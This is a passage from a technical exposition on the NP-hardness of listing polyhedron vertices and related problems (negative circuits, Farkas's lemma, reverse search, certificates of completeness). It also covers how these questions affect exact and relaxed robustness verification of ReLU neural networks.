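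We can now read an assignment off the circuit. For each variable Xᵢ, we make Xᵢ true if the circuit used the path for "not Xᵢ" and false if it used the path for Xᵢ. In each clause, the circuit went through a gadget whose nodes a and b it had not visited before, so the term there is true and the clause is satisfied. The formula is therefore satisfiable.

So a negative circuit outside the list exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and constructing the graph takes O(mn) steps. The graph's arcs have weights −2, −1 and 1. Splitting each arc of weight −2 into two arcs of weight −1 leaves only the weights −1 and 1.

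For undirected graphs, Khachiyan and colleagues prove the same theorem with a different gadget, a hexagon of six edges of weight −1 with four edges of weight 5/2 leading out of it. The hexagon, with weight −6, is the trivial circuit. They state that any other circuit has weight 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in a gadget, but they overlook circuits that cross the same hexagon twice, which have weight 6 or 8 there. This error doesn't affect the proof, which only needs these weights to be non-negative, and to be zero only if the circuit follows an intended path or avoids the gadget.

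### From circuits to contradictory inequalities

The first step towards geometry turns each arc into a linear inequality. We assign an unknown number x_v to each node v, and for an arc from u to v with weight w we write

x_v − x_u ≤ w.

If we add the inequalities along a circuit, every unknown appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is 0 and the right side is the weight of the circuit. A negative circuit therefore gives a contradiction. For a trivial circuit, the inequalities are x_b − x_a ≤ −2 and x_a − x_b ≤ −2, and their sum is 0 ≤ −4.

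Tibor Gallai proved in 1958 that if a graph has no negative circuit, there are numbers x_v, which he called potentials, that satisfy all the inequalities at once. So a set of these inequalities is contradictory exactly when the corresponding arcs contain a negative circuit.

A minimal infeasible subsystem is a contradictory set of inequalities that becomes satisfiable if we drop any one of them. In the system above, these subsystems correspond one-to-one with the negative circuits. It follows that listing all minimal infeasible subsystems of a system of linear inequalities is NP-hard, even if each inequality involves at most two variables (Corollary 1). Here and for the other listing problems below, "NP-hard" refers to the completeness question.

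### From contradictory inequalities to vertices

The second step applies to any system of linear inequalities Ax ≥ b that has no solution. By Farkas's lemma, there is always a simple proof that it has none. We can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them so that all the variables cancel and the result is 0 ≥ 1. The multipliers y that achieve this form a polyhedron of their own,

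Q = { y ≥ 0 : yᵀA = 0, yᵀb = 1 }.

John Gleeson and Jennifer Ryan introduced it in 1990 as the alternative polyhedron and observed that its vertices correspond one to one with the minimal infeasible subsystems. At each vertex, the inequalities with positive multipliers form the corresponding subsystem.

Take the three inequalities x ≥ 1, −x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 1. The variable x cancels if y₁ − y₂ − y₃ = 0, and the right side becomes 1 if y₁ + y₃ = 1. Together with y ≥ 0, these equations describe a line segment whose ends are the two vertices:

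| Vertex of Q | Inequalities it uses | Their weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | x ≥ 1 and −x ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 1 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | x ≥ 1 and −x ≥ 1 | 0 ≥ 1 |

These are the two minimal contradictions in the system. The remaining pair, −x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 1, is satisfied by x = −1, and no vertex corresponds to it. The midpoint of the segment, (3/4, 1/2, 1/4), also proves a contradiction, but it uses all three inequalities when two are enough.

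The same holds in general. Suppose a point y of Q uses more inequalities than necessary, meaning that another point y′ of Q uses only some of them. We can then move slightly from y towards y′, or slightly in the opposite direction, without making any multiplier negative. Both moves stay inside Q, so y lies strictly between two other points of Q and isn't a vertex.

The inequalities of a graph have one multiplier per arc. The unknown at a node cancels if the multipliers on the incoming arcs add up to the same total as those on the outgoing arcs, so the multipliers in Q describe a flow through the graph. The remaining equation requires the weights, each multiplied by the flow on its arc, to add up to −1. A vertex of Q is a flow around a single negative circuit C, with −1/w(C) on each arc of C. In the example, a trivial circuit gives a vertex with 1/4 in two coordinates and 0 in the other 53.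 The 22-arc circuit gives a vertex with 1 in 22 coordinates and 0 in the other 33.

Together, the two steps imply that listing all vertices of a polyhedron given by its inequalities is NP-hard (Corollary 2). The example formula gives a polyhedron with 55 coordinates and 113 inequalities, counting each equation as two. Nine vertices are known in advance, and a tenth exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

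The known list is no longer than the formula, so the problem is hard even when the list is short. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the polyhedron has exactly one vertex per occurrence of a term. An output-polynomial algorithm would print these vertices and have to stop soon afterwards, which would prove that no satisfying assignment exists.

Following the edges from vertex to vertex doesn't help, because too many inequalities hold with equality at the vertices. The equations leave the example polyhedron with 27 dimensions, so 27 inequalities are enough to fix a vertex. At the vertex of a trivial circuit, 53 inequalities hold with equality.

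### Why these polyhedra are unbounded

The alternative polyhedron is unbounded if some multipliers, not all zero, produce 0 ≥ 0, because adding any positive multiple of them to a proof of 0 ≥ 1 gives another proof of 0 ≥ 1. The three inequalities above have no such multipliers, so their polyhedron, a segment, is bounded. But if we append x ≥ 0 as a fourth inequality, adding it to −x ≥ 0 gives 0 ≥ 0, and the polyhedron becomes unbounded in the direction (0, 1, 0, 1).

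In the graph, we get such a direction by combining a negative circuit with a positive one. The positive circuit starts at u₀, enters the gadget for X₁ in the first clause, takes the shortcut to u₄, goes through the other two clauses to u₆, and returns to u₀. The shortcut has weight 2 and the closing arc has weight −1, so the circuit has weight 1. Four units of flow around it and one unit around a trivial circuit have a total weight of 0. We can add this combination to any point of the polyhedron as often as we like.

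Cutting the polyhedron off far away would make it bounded, but every unbounded edge would then end in a new vertex. There can be exponentially many of these new vertices, so a listing algorithm could run for exponential time before it has to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to polytopes (bounded polyhedra), and Khachiyan and colleagues leave that case open.

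### Listing only some of the vertices

Corollaries 3 and 4 do apply to bounded polyhedra, but they concern only part of the vertex list.

If we require the amounts on all the arcs to add up to 1, instead of fixing the total weight, the flows on the graph form a polytope with one vertex for every circuit, negative or not. Listing all its vertices is easy, because listing all circuits is easy. The vertices for negative circuits are those where the flow has negative total weight, so they lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane. This gives Corollary 3, which states that listing the vertices of a polyhedron that lie in a given half-space (everything strictly on one side of a hyperplane) is NP-hard, even if the polyhedron is bounded. Listing all the vertices and discarding those outside the half-space can be inefficient, because there may be exponentially more vertices in total than in the half-space.

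Finding one vertex in the half-space is much easier if the polyhedron is bounded. We solve a linear program to find the vertex farthest in the direction of the half-space, then check whether it lies inside. A verifier checking a single activation pattern has this bounded case. On an unbounded polyhedron, the linear program's objective may grow without limit, which leaves open whether the half-space contains a vertex. Khachiyan and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Fukuda, Liebling and Margot, who proved that deciding whether such a vertex exists is NP-hard for unbounded polyhedra.

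For Corollary 4, we cut the polytope of flows along the hyperplane where the total weight is zero and keep the side where it is negative. The cut creates a new face, which may have many new vertices. The vertices outside this face are those that belong to negative circuits. So given a polytope and one of its faces, listing the vertices outside that face is NP-hard.

### Vertices with coordinates 0 and 1

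The vertices in the original construction have coordinates 0, 1/4 and 1. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2008), in *Characterization of the vertices and extreme directions of the negative cycle polyhedron*, showed that the theorem holds even for polyhedra whose vertices have only the coordinates 0 and 1. This is surprising because the vertices of such a polyhedron are easy to list when it is bounded.

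The flow at a vertex is −1/w(C) on each arc of the circuit, so it is enough to make every negative circuit weigh exactly −1. Boros and colleagues keep the graph but change the gadget's weights. The variable path p → a → b → q now has weights 1/2, −1/2 and 0, and the clause path r → b → a → s has weights 0, −1/2 and 1/2. Both paths still have total weight 0, and the trivial circuit between a and b has weight −1, the same as a circuit that encodes a satisfying assignment.

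The shortcuts are no longer symmetric, since going through a gadget from the variable side to the clause side has weight 1 and going back has weight 0. We therefore have to check that the weight-0 shortcuts don't create new negative circuits. A circuit that uses the closing arc starts on the variable side and ends on the clause side. If it also takes a weight-0 shortcut back, it has to cross to the clause side at least twice. It can cross only once through u₃, so it uses at least one shortcut of weight 1, and its total weight is at least 0. Among circuits that don't use the closing arc, only the trivial ones are negative.

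In the 2008 version, Boros and colleagues state in a lemma that every circuit with a free shortcut also contains a paid one. This is false for some circuits that avoid the closing arc, but those circuits have weight 0 and don't affect the theorem. *The Negative Cycles Polyhedron and Hardness of Checking Some Polyhedral Properties*, the 2011 version by Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, states the lemma correctly. Both versions count the nodes before merging the two copies of a and b in each gadget. This gives 46 nodes for the example formula, though the finished graph has 28.

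For a formula with m clauses of three terms each, the polyhedron has 18m + 1 coordinates and 3m vertices known from the start, according to *On Computing the Vertex Centroid of a Polyhedron* (2008). Any further vertex must come from a circuit that uses the closing arc. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a polyhedron has a vertex at which a given coordinate is positive. Linear programming can efficiently find a point of the polyhedron where that coordinate is positive, but the point need not be a vertex.

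Boros and colleagues obtain two more results by changing the weight of the closing arc. If the weight is −1/2, the trivial circuits still give vertices with coordinates 0 and 1, but a satisfying assignment gives a vertex with coordinates 0 and 2. So even if we know that all vertices of a polyhedron have whole-number coordinates, it is NP-hard to tell whether those coordinates are all 0 or 1. If the weight is −3, a satisfying assignment gives a vertex with a coordinate of 1/3, while the coordinates of all other vertices are 0, 1/2 or 1. It is therefore also NP-hard to decide whether a polyhedron's vertex coordinates are all 0, 1/2 or 1. This property is useful in optimisation because rounding up the halves can turn a linear program's solution into a whole-number one whose objective value is at most twice the optimum.

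The 0/1 theorem also has a consequence for bounded polyhedra, or polytopes. *Forbidden vertices* (2013) proves that it is NP-hard to minimise a linear function over the vertices of a polytope that are not on a given list. The proof starts from one of the unbounded polyhedra above, with n non-negative coordinates. The coordinates of each vertex are 0 or 1, so they add up to at most n. Requiring the sum to be at most n + 1 makes the polyhedron bounded and keeps all the old vertices, and the coordinates of every new vertex add up to n + 1. The minimum sum over the vertices not on the list is therefore at most n exactly when the original polyhedron has a vertex that is not on the list. With an empty list, the problem is an ordinary linear program.

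## What is known when the polyhedron is bounded, as it is in robustness problems?

Nobody knows whether an algorithm can list the vertices of every polytope (a bounded polyhedron) in output-polynomial time. Khachiyan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for all polyhedra unless P = NP, but their proof relies on unbounded ones, so it doesn't cover the pieces of a ReLU network inside a bounded region, which are polytopes. Kaibel and Pfetsch list the bounded case as open in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*. In October 2026, *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* still described an easier question as open: whether a complete vertex list of a polytope always has a short proof that it is complete. If an output-polynomial algorithm exists, the answer is yes, because anyone could check the list by running the algorithm.

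### From vertices to facets and back

A polytope's facets are its flat sides of the highest dimension, such as the six square faces of a cube. Finding a polytope's vertices from its facets is exactly as hard as the reverse.

Suppose the origin lies inside the polytope. Scale every inequality to the form a·x ≤ 1 and treat its coefficients a as a point. If no inequality is redundant, these points are the vertices of a second polytope, called the polar, and each vertex v of the original gives a facet v·x ≤ 1 of the polar. For the square with x and y between −1 and 1, the four inequalities give the points (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), which are the corners of a diamond. The corner (1,1) of the square gives the side x + y ≤ 1 of the diamond. In higher dimensions, the polar of such a box is a Manhattan ball. An algorithm that lists vertices from inequalities can therefore list facets from vertices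 by running on the polar, and vice versa.

Kaibel and Pfetsch list a third equivalent problem, polytope verification, which is to decide whether a polytope P given by its inequalities is the same as a polytope Q given by its vertices. We can easily check that Q lies inside P by testing each vertex of Q against each inequality. The difficulty is in checking that P lies inside Q. Robert Freund and James Orlin proved that this is coNP-complete for an arbitrary pair of polytopes. But in polytope verification we already know that Q lies inside P, and nobody has shown that the problem stays hard with this extra information.

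### Rays first, then vertices

An unbounded polyhedron has unbounded edges, or extreme rays, as well as vertices. The hardness theorem implies that no algorithm can list the vertices first and then the rays in incremental polynomial time, unless P = NP. Khachiyan and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that an algorithm could list the rays first and then the vertices in incremental polynomial time if listing the vertices of polytopes turned out to be easy.

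Their proof cuts the polyhedron off far away. In the wedge where x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, for example, adding x + y ≤ M for some large M creates a new side with two vertices, (M,0) and (0,M), one for each ray. In general, the new side is a polytope whose vertices correspond to the rays, so a fast algorithm for polytopes would list the rays. Running the same algorithm on the whole cut polyhedron, which is also a polytope, would then give the original vertices. The rays are already part of the output by then, so the algorithm can take time polynomial in their number to find the next vertex. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because there may be exponentially more rays than vertices.

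The polyhedra from the hardness proof are poor candidates for a proof about polytopes. Boros and colleagues show that, in their 0/1 version of the construction, listing the vertices and the directions of the rays together is easy if no clause has only one term. Each direction comes either from a circuit of weight zero or from a pair of circuits, one negative and one positive, whose union contains no other circuit. These graphs have at most twice as many circuits as directions, so listing every circuit doesn't take too long. This doesn't hold for every graph. Boros and colleagues describe one with more than 2^k positive circuits but only 2k such pairs. A proof that listing these pairs is NP-hard in general would imply that listing the vertices of polytopes is NP-hard too.

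### Long lists and slow listing

A program may be slow because the list of vertices is long or because it does a lot of work for each vertex, but only the second can prevent it from running in output-polynomial time.

The length of the vertex list depends on more than the number of inequalities. A cube in 18 dimensions has 36 facets and 262,144 vertices. A cyclic polytope has the most facets possible for its dimension and number of vertices. Its polar can have 6,249,100 vertices with the same dimension and number of facets as the cube. Peter McMullen's upper bound theorem shows that no polytope with that dimension and number of facets has more.

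Small whole-number coefficients can keep the list of vertices shorter. In *On the Vertices of Delta-modular Polyhedra*, Bludov, Gribanov and colleagues (2025) prove that a d-dimensional polytope with integer coefficients has at most d!·V·Δ vertices, where V is the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball and Δ is the largest absolute determinant formed from the coefficients of d of the inequalities. In the plane with Δ = 1, the bound is 2π, so there are at most six vertices. The hexagon where x, y and x − y all lie between −1 and 1 has exactly six.

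### Double description

The double description method, from 1953, adds the inequalities one at a time and keeps an up-to-date vertex list. For each new inequality, it

1. tests every vertex on the current list,
2. discards the vertices that violate the inequality, and
3. adds a new vertex wherever an edge crosses the new boundary.

For example, if we add x + y ≤ 1.5 to the square with x and y between 0 and 1, the corner (1,1) violates the new inequality and is removed from the list. The two edges that met there cross the new boundary at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so the new list has five vertices. If the first few inequalities define an unbounded polyhedron, the method also keeps a list of rays.

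When a method adds inequalities one at a time, its intermediate lists of vertices can be much longer than the final one. For example, the polytope of points in 20 dimensions whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1 has only 21 vertices, the origin and one on each axis. If the method adds the limits on the single coordinates first, it builds the whole cube with its 1,048,576 vertices, and the limit on the sum then removes all but 21. If it adds the limit on the sum right after requiring all coordinates to be non-negative, it never needs more than 21 vertices. However, a good order isn't enough in general. Khachiyan and colleagues cite analyses showing that every general-purpose method known at the time can take more than polynomial time relative to the size of its output.

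### Reverse search and degenerate vertices

David Avis and Komei Fukuda published reverse search, which runs the simplex method backwards, in 1992. With a fixed linear function and a fixed rule for choosing the next step, the simplex method follows exactly one path from each vertex to the best one. These paths form a tree with the best vertex at its root. Reverse search starts at the root and checks each neighbour of the current vertex, moving to a neighbour only if the simplex method would step from there back to the current vertex.

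For example, suppose we minimise x + 2y on the square above, always stepping to the neighbour with the lowest value. The root is the minimum, (0,0). The simplex method steps there from both (1,0) and (0,1), so reverse search visits both from the root. From (1,1), the simplex method steps to (1,0), where the value is 1, rather than to (0,1), where it is 2. Reverse search therefore visits (1,1) from (1,0) but not from (0,1). It visits every vertex once without storing the ones it has already visited, and several processors can explore different branches at once.

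Strictly speaking, the method moves between bases rather than vertices. A basis is a set of d inequalities that all hold with equality at exactly one point, which must also satisfy the remaining inequalities. A vertex has a single basis if exactly d inequalities hold with equality there, but if more do, it is called degenerate and can have many bases. For example, the octahedron, which is the Manhattan ball in three dimensions, has eight facets. Four of them meet at each vertex, and the inequalities for any three of those four form a basis.

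The program lrslib, a widely used implementation of reverse search, reduces the repetition by shifting each inequality slightly outwards by a different amount. This splits each degenerate vertex into several non-degenerate ones that lie close together, and lrslib visits only their bases. For the octahedron, two of the four bases at each vertex remain, for a total of 12. The d-dimensional version of the octahedron has only 2d vertices, but 2·d! bases remain.

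*Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* includes timings of lrslib that show both kinds of difficulty:

| Polytope | Inequalities | Vertices | Bases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 20 dimensions | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 55 s |
| Polar of a cyclic polytope, 18 dimensions | 36 | 6,249,100 | 6,249,100 | 2,536 s |
| Manhattan ball, 10 dimensions | 1,024 | 20 | 7,257,600 | 4,287 s |

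The first two polytopes have many vertices, and lrslib prints thousands of them per second. For the Manhattan ball, it takes more than an hour to print 20. The 1,024 inequalities alone don't explain the slowness, because d! eventually outgrows every polynomial in 2^d.

Knowing in advance whether a polytope has degenerate vertices would help, but Kaibel and Pfetsch report that deciding this is NP-complete when the polytope is given by inequalities. In practice, a program can first try the easy case, where no vertex is degenerate. *Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) does this to find the exact vertices of more than 150,000 small polytopes in four and five dimensions. It gets a candidate list from Qhull, a fast program with rounding errors, then uses exact arithmetic to check that every edge from a listed vertex leads to another listed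 vertex. If the check fails, for instance at a degenerate vertex, it uses the slower double description program cddlib instead.

### Polytopes whose vertices are easy to list

A polytope is simple if it has no degenerate vertices. Reverse search lists the vertices of a simple polytope in output-polynomial time. Another algorithm, by David Bremner, Fukuda and Ambros Marzetta, does the same for simplicial polytopes, whose facets have as few vertices as possible. Manhattan balls are simplicial, so the third row of the table reflects a weakness of reverse search rather than a polytope whose vertices are hard to list.

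If the dimension d is fixed, Bernard Chazelle's algorithm lists the vertices of a polyhedron defined by m inequalities in time proportional to m^⌊d/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is polynomial in m, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case, because the list can be that long. But for an image of 784 pixels, the exponent would be 392.

Khachiyan and colleagues also mention efficient algorithms for polytopes that describe network flows and for polyhedra with at most two variables in each inequality. The second result is compatible with their hardness result for the minimal contradictions in such systems, because those contradictions correspond to the vertices of a different polyhedron, whose inequalities can have many variables.

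The vertices of a 0/1 polytope, where every vertex has only the coordinates 0 and 1, are easy to list by fixing one coordinate at a time. For each value 0 or 1, a linear program decides whether the polytope contains a point with x₁ equal to that value. If it does, all such points form a face, and every vertex of that face is also a vertex of the polytope. We can then fix x₂ within that face in the same way, and so on, and every choice we keep leads to at least one vertex. This argument fails for unbounded 0/1 polyhedra, because their points can have coordinates above 1, so the points with x₁ = 1 need not form a face.

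Michael Bussieck and Marco Lübbecke published an algorithm of this kind in 1998. For each vertex, it solves a number of linear programs proportional to n, the number of coordinates. Arturo Merino and Torsten Mütze reduced this to about log n in 2024. *Faster and Simpler Traversal of 0/1-Polytopes* (Fink, Hladík and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to a constant average of about four. Its algorithm also moves from each vertex to the next along an edge of the polytope.

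### Counting vertices, and other hard problems

Counting the vertices of a polytope is hard even when listing them is easy. Martin Dyer and Nathan Linial independently proved that exact counting is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Dyer also proved that deciding whether a polytope has at least k vertices is NP-hard, even for simple polytopes. These results are consistent with reverse search, which may take exponential time if there are exponentially many vertices. A polynomial-time counting algorithm isn't allowed that extra time, because it outputs only a single number.

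Guo and Jerrum (2026) prove in *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* that, unless RP = NP, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of vertices of every 0/1 polytope to within any chosen percentage. RP = NP is the counterpart of P = NP for randomised algorithms. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the main ideas of the proof.

The proof starts from a graph and assigns two coordinates between 0 and 1 to each node. For each edge, the four coordinates at its ends must add up to at least 2. Guo and Jerrum show that the vertices of the resulting polytope are exactly the points that satisfy these conditions with every coordinate equal to 0 or 1. For a graph with a single edge, 11 of the 16 possible choices of zeros and ones qualify, so the polytope has 11 vertices. Steven Kelk had earlier shown that the number of qualifying choices is hard to estimate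 for general graphs.

Some basic operations on polytopes are also NP-hard. One is computing the facets of the Minkowski sum of two polytopes given by inequalities. This sum is the set of all points obtained by adding a point from one polytope to a point from the other. It is also hard to compute the vertices of an intersection when one polytope is given by its vertices and the other by inequalities. If both are given by inequalities, we can describe the intersection by combining the two lists. Computing the inequalities of a projection from those of the original polytope is hard too, but if we have the vertices, we only need to project each one and remove those that are no longer vertices.

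Monotone dualization is another listing problem: given a family of sets, list all minimal sets that share an element with each of them. Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026), in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, show that it has no output-polynomial algorithm if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That hypothesis was refuted later the same month, but their reduction also rules out such an algorithm under the weaker hypothesis that Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose as a replacement in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Khachiyan and colleagues connect dualization to listing minimal sets of vectors whose convex hull has the origin in its interior. The vertices of a polytope correspond to a version in which the origin may also lie on the boundary, so the hardness of dualization doesn't settle whether listing the vertices of a bounded polyhedron is hard.

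### Certifying that a list is complete

Checking that each point on a list is a vertex is easy, but it doesn't show that no vertex is missing. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* gives a method for checking that the list is complete, using the proof assistant Rocq (a program that verifies formal proofs).

The method uses the fact that every vertex is the single farthest point of the polytope in some direction. The list is therefore complete if, for every direction, at least one listed point is as far out as any point of the polytope. The directions in which a given vertex is farthest form a cone, spanned by the coefficient vectors of the inequalities that hold with equality there. For the square with x and y between −1 and 1, the four cones are the four quadrants. Together they cover the plane, so the list of four corners is complete. Without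 the corner (1,1), the quadrant where both coordinates are positive is uncovered.

In higher dimensions, the certificate splits each cone into tiles, where a tile is spanned by the coefficient vectors of d inequalities. The checker doesn't need to confirm that the tiles fit together properly. It mainly checks that

- every set of d − 1 inequalities that belongs to some tile belongs to an even number of tiles, and
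- one test direction lies in an odd number of tiles.

Suppose we turn gradually from the test direction to any other direction. Whenever we cross a tile boundary, the first condition ensures that the number of tiles containing our current direction changes by an even amount. The number therefore stays odd and can't be zero, so the tiles cover every direction. In the square, each of the four inequalities belongs to two tiles. Without the corner (1,1), two of the inequalities would each belong to only one tile, and the check would fail.

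Most of this work is comparing sets of inequalities, which is much faster than solving equations. When compiled to ordinary machine code, the checker is faster than lrslib on every polytope tested, by a factor of 1.7 for cubes and up to 50 for Manhattan balls. But it gets the tiles from lrslib's output, so its running time adds to lrslib's. Inside Rocq, the check is usually slower than lrslib, and checking the vertices and edges of the 20-dimensional cube takes 1,770 seconds. The formal proof is not quite complete, since the parity argument and the correctness of the edge check have so far been proved only on paper.

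Two of the test polytopes are counterexamples to the Hirsch conjecture, which Francisco Santos refuted in 2012. The conjecture was that a path of at most n − d edges connects any two vertices of a d-dimensional polytope with n facets. The simplex method for linear programming moves along edges, so the greatest distance between two vertices, counted in edges, is a lower bound on its number of steps in the worst case. Checking the smaller counterexample, which has 36,425 vertices in 20 dimensions, takes about 30 seconds on a laptop, compared with more than an hour for an earlier method.

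The certificate has one tile for each basis that lrslib visits. For a simple polytope, that is one tile per vertex, so the certificate is short. For the Manhattan ball in 10 dimensions, which has 20 vertices, the certificate has over seven million tiles. Applying the method to the polar, a cube, avoids the problem in this case, but nobody has found a way to keep the certificate short for every polytope.

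## Where do verifiers list vertices, and is that why certification is hard?

Some verifiers list vertices when they compute the set of all possible outputs, approximate several ReLU units jointly, or move from one linear piece of the network to the next. The amount of computation this takes depends on the method, and most of these tasks can also be done without listing vertices.

### Pushing the input region through the network

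A network's reachable set is the set of all outputs it produces on the allowed inputs. A verifier that has this set can decide whether the network is robust by checking the set for a bad output.

To compute the set exactly, a verifier pushes the input region through the network layer by layer. A layer's weights and constants turn one polytope into another. The ReLU step is harder because of unstable units, which are on for some points of the polytope and off for others. Each unstable unit cuts the polytope in two where its z is zero. The piece where the unit is on stays the same, while the other piece is flattened because the unit's output there is 0.

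The two-unit network from the first section computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ on the square from −1 to 1. This maps the square to a diamond with corners (2,0), (0,2), (−2,0) and (0,−2), which the two units cut into four triangles. ReLU leaves the triangle where both units are on unchanged, flattens two others onto that triangle's sides, and shrinks the last one to the origin. The layer's reachable set is therefore the triangle with corners (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2). The margin is 2.5 minus the sum of the two outputs, so its lowest value is 0.5, as before.

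In a deeper network, each piece goes through the next layer separately and may split again, so there can be one piece per activation pattern at the end.

### How to store a polytope

The cost per piece depends on how the verifier stores it:

| Stored form | Applying the weights | Cutting where a unit switches |
|---|---|---|
| Vertices | multiply each vertex | find the edges that cross the cut |
| Inequalities | in general, convert to vertices and back | add one inequality |
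| Star set | multiply two matrices | add one inequality |

ExactReach, an early exact method, stores each piece as inequalities. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an implementation that converts the inequalities to vertices at each layer, multiplies the vertices by the weights, and converts the result back to inequalities. The first conversion is vertex enumeration and the second is its reverse, and the implementation performs both once for every piece at every layer.

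A star set avoids the conversions. It consists of a polytope, given by inequalities, and a linear formula that maps each point of the polytope to a point in the current layer. Applying the weights changes only the formula, and cutting changes only the inequalities. If the polytope is the input region, the star set for an activation pattern consists of the inequalities that define where the pattern applies and the formula Tx + t, both derived in the first section. Linear programs then determine whether a piece is empty and whether it contains a bad output. *NNV* (2020) describes a verification tool of the same name that reduces the number of linear programs by first estimating the range of each unit with little computation.

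The standard test for these methods is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact analysis with star sets was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on these networks, and over 70 times faster than a method from the same researchers that stored polyhedra instead. Dropping the conversions therefore saved a lot of time, but it didn't reduce the number of pieces, which can still be exponential.

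Storing vertices can still work well when a network has few inputs. According to the same review, a method based on face lattices was faster still on ACAS Xu. A face lattice records all the faces of a polytope, from vertices to facets, and which faces contain which others. A box with five inputs has only 32 vertices and 243 faces, counting the box itself, so storing its lattice takes little memory. A box around a 784-pixel image has too many vertices and faces for a method that lists either to store even the input region. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which introduced the method, acknowledges that the lattice becomes complicated in high dimensions.

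Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, store only the vertices. They report that their exact algorithm beats earlier results on ACAS Xu. They also give an approximate algorithm, which replaces the pieces after each layer by a single polytope meant to contain them all. It

1. multiplies each vertex by the weights and adds the constants,
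2. tests every pair of vertices to see whether an edge joins them,
3. adds a point wherever an edge crosses the boundary between a unit's on and off sides,
4. applies ReLU to all these points, and
5. removes every point that is a weighted average of the others.

As printed, this algorithm can miss outputs. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and three units with z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ and z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 2. The algorithm uses only the corners of the input square and the midpoints of its sides, where y₃ − 2y₁ − 2y₂ is at most 1. At the centre, the outputs (y₁, y₂, y₃) are (0, 0, 2), so this expression equals 2 and the output lies outside the computed polytope. If the margin were 1.5 − y₃ + 2y₁ + 2y₂, the algorithm would report a minimum of 0.5, although the margin at the centre is −0.5. The first two units switch at the centre, but the algorithm misses it because the centre lies on no edge of the square.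 Cutting the square along one unit's boundary at a time fixes this, because the first cut creates an edge through the centre, and the second unit's boundary crosses that edge there.

### Approximating several units together

A verifier can avoid splitting the polytope at unstable units by using a relaxation, which replaces the exact behaviour of the units with a larger set. The simplest relaxation treats each unit separately. If z lies between −2 and 2, the points (z, ReLU(z)) form a bent line, and the smallest convex set containing it is a triangle whose upper side is y = z/2 + 1.

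In the two-unit example, adding the upper sides for both units gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The margin is then at least −0.5, which proves nothing. The bound is loose because it allows both outputs to be large at once, whereas in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2. Taking the convex hull of both units' inputs and outputs together, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them, gives

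y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

The margin is now at least 0.5, which is the exact answer.

In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) derive the same inequality for a diamond with one corner cut off. Their verifier, also called PRIMA, divides each layer into small overlapping groups, usually of three units each. For a group of k units, it encloses the possible inputs in a polytope with at most 3^k − 1 inequalities, which is 26 for three units. It then splits this polytope into up to 2^k parts, one for each on-off combination, and joins the parts in pairs while adding the outputs one at a time. Each join requires the convex hull of two polytopes.

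The double description method from the previous section could compute these hulls. Taking the convex hull of two polytopes corresponds to intersecting their polars, so the method adds the inequalities of one polar to the other, one at a time, and updates the vertex list after each. The list can grow quadratically at every step. PRIMA instead adds all the inequalities at once. It draws a line from each vertex that satisfies them all to each vertex that violates at least one, and keeps the first point where the line meets a new boundary. The resulting hull is exact in up to three dimensions, but in higher dimensions this step can miss vertices, so the polar may come out too small. A smaller polar corresponds to a larger original polytope, so the result still contains the true hull and a "robust" verdict from the verifier can be trusted.

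Müller and colleagues report that, for a group of four ReLU units, computing the exact hull takes several minutes, while PRIMA approximates it in less than 50 milliseconds. For groups of three units in a network with five layers of 100 units, PRIMA was on average 200 times faster than the exact computation and only slightly less precise. On this network, which classifies handwritten digits, PRIMA verified 510 of the 960 correctly classified images, in an average of 159 seconds each. Its predecessor kPoly, which computes exact hulls for its groups, verified 441 in an average of 307 seconds each. Attacks found no counterexample for 842 of the images, so 332 remained undecided with PRIMA. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the exact hull of every layer can miss the true bound, so more precise hulls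 alone might not settle these images.

### Is joining polytopes NP-hard?

Müller and colleagues call both vertex enumeration and its reverse, computing the inequalities from the vertices, "NP-hard in general", but cite no source. Khachiyan and colleagues proved that vertex enumeration is NP-hard for unbounded polyhedra. The polytopes in PRIMA are bounded, and whether vertex enumeration is NP-hard for bounded polyhedra is an open question.

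But PRIMA has to join two polytopes, which is a different problem. Tiwary (2007), in *On the Hardness of Minkowski Addition and Related Operations*, shows that this is hard even for bounded polytopes. Given two polytopes by their inequalities, no algorithm can list the facets of the convex hull of their union in output-polynomial time unless P = NP.

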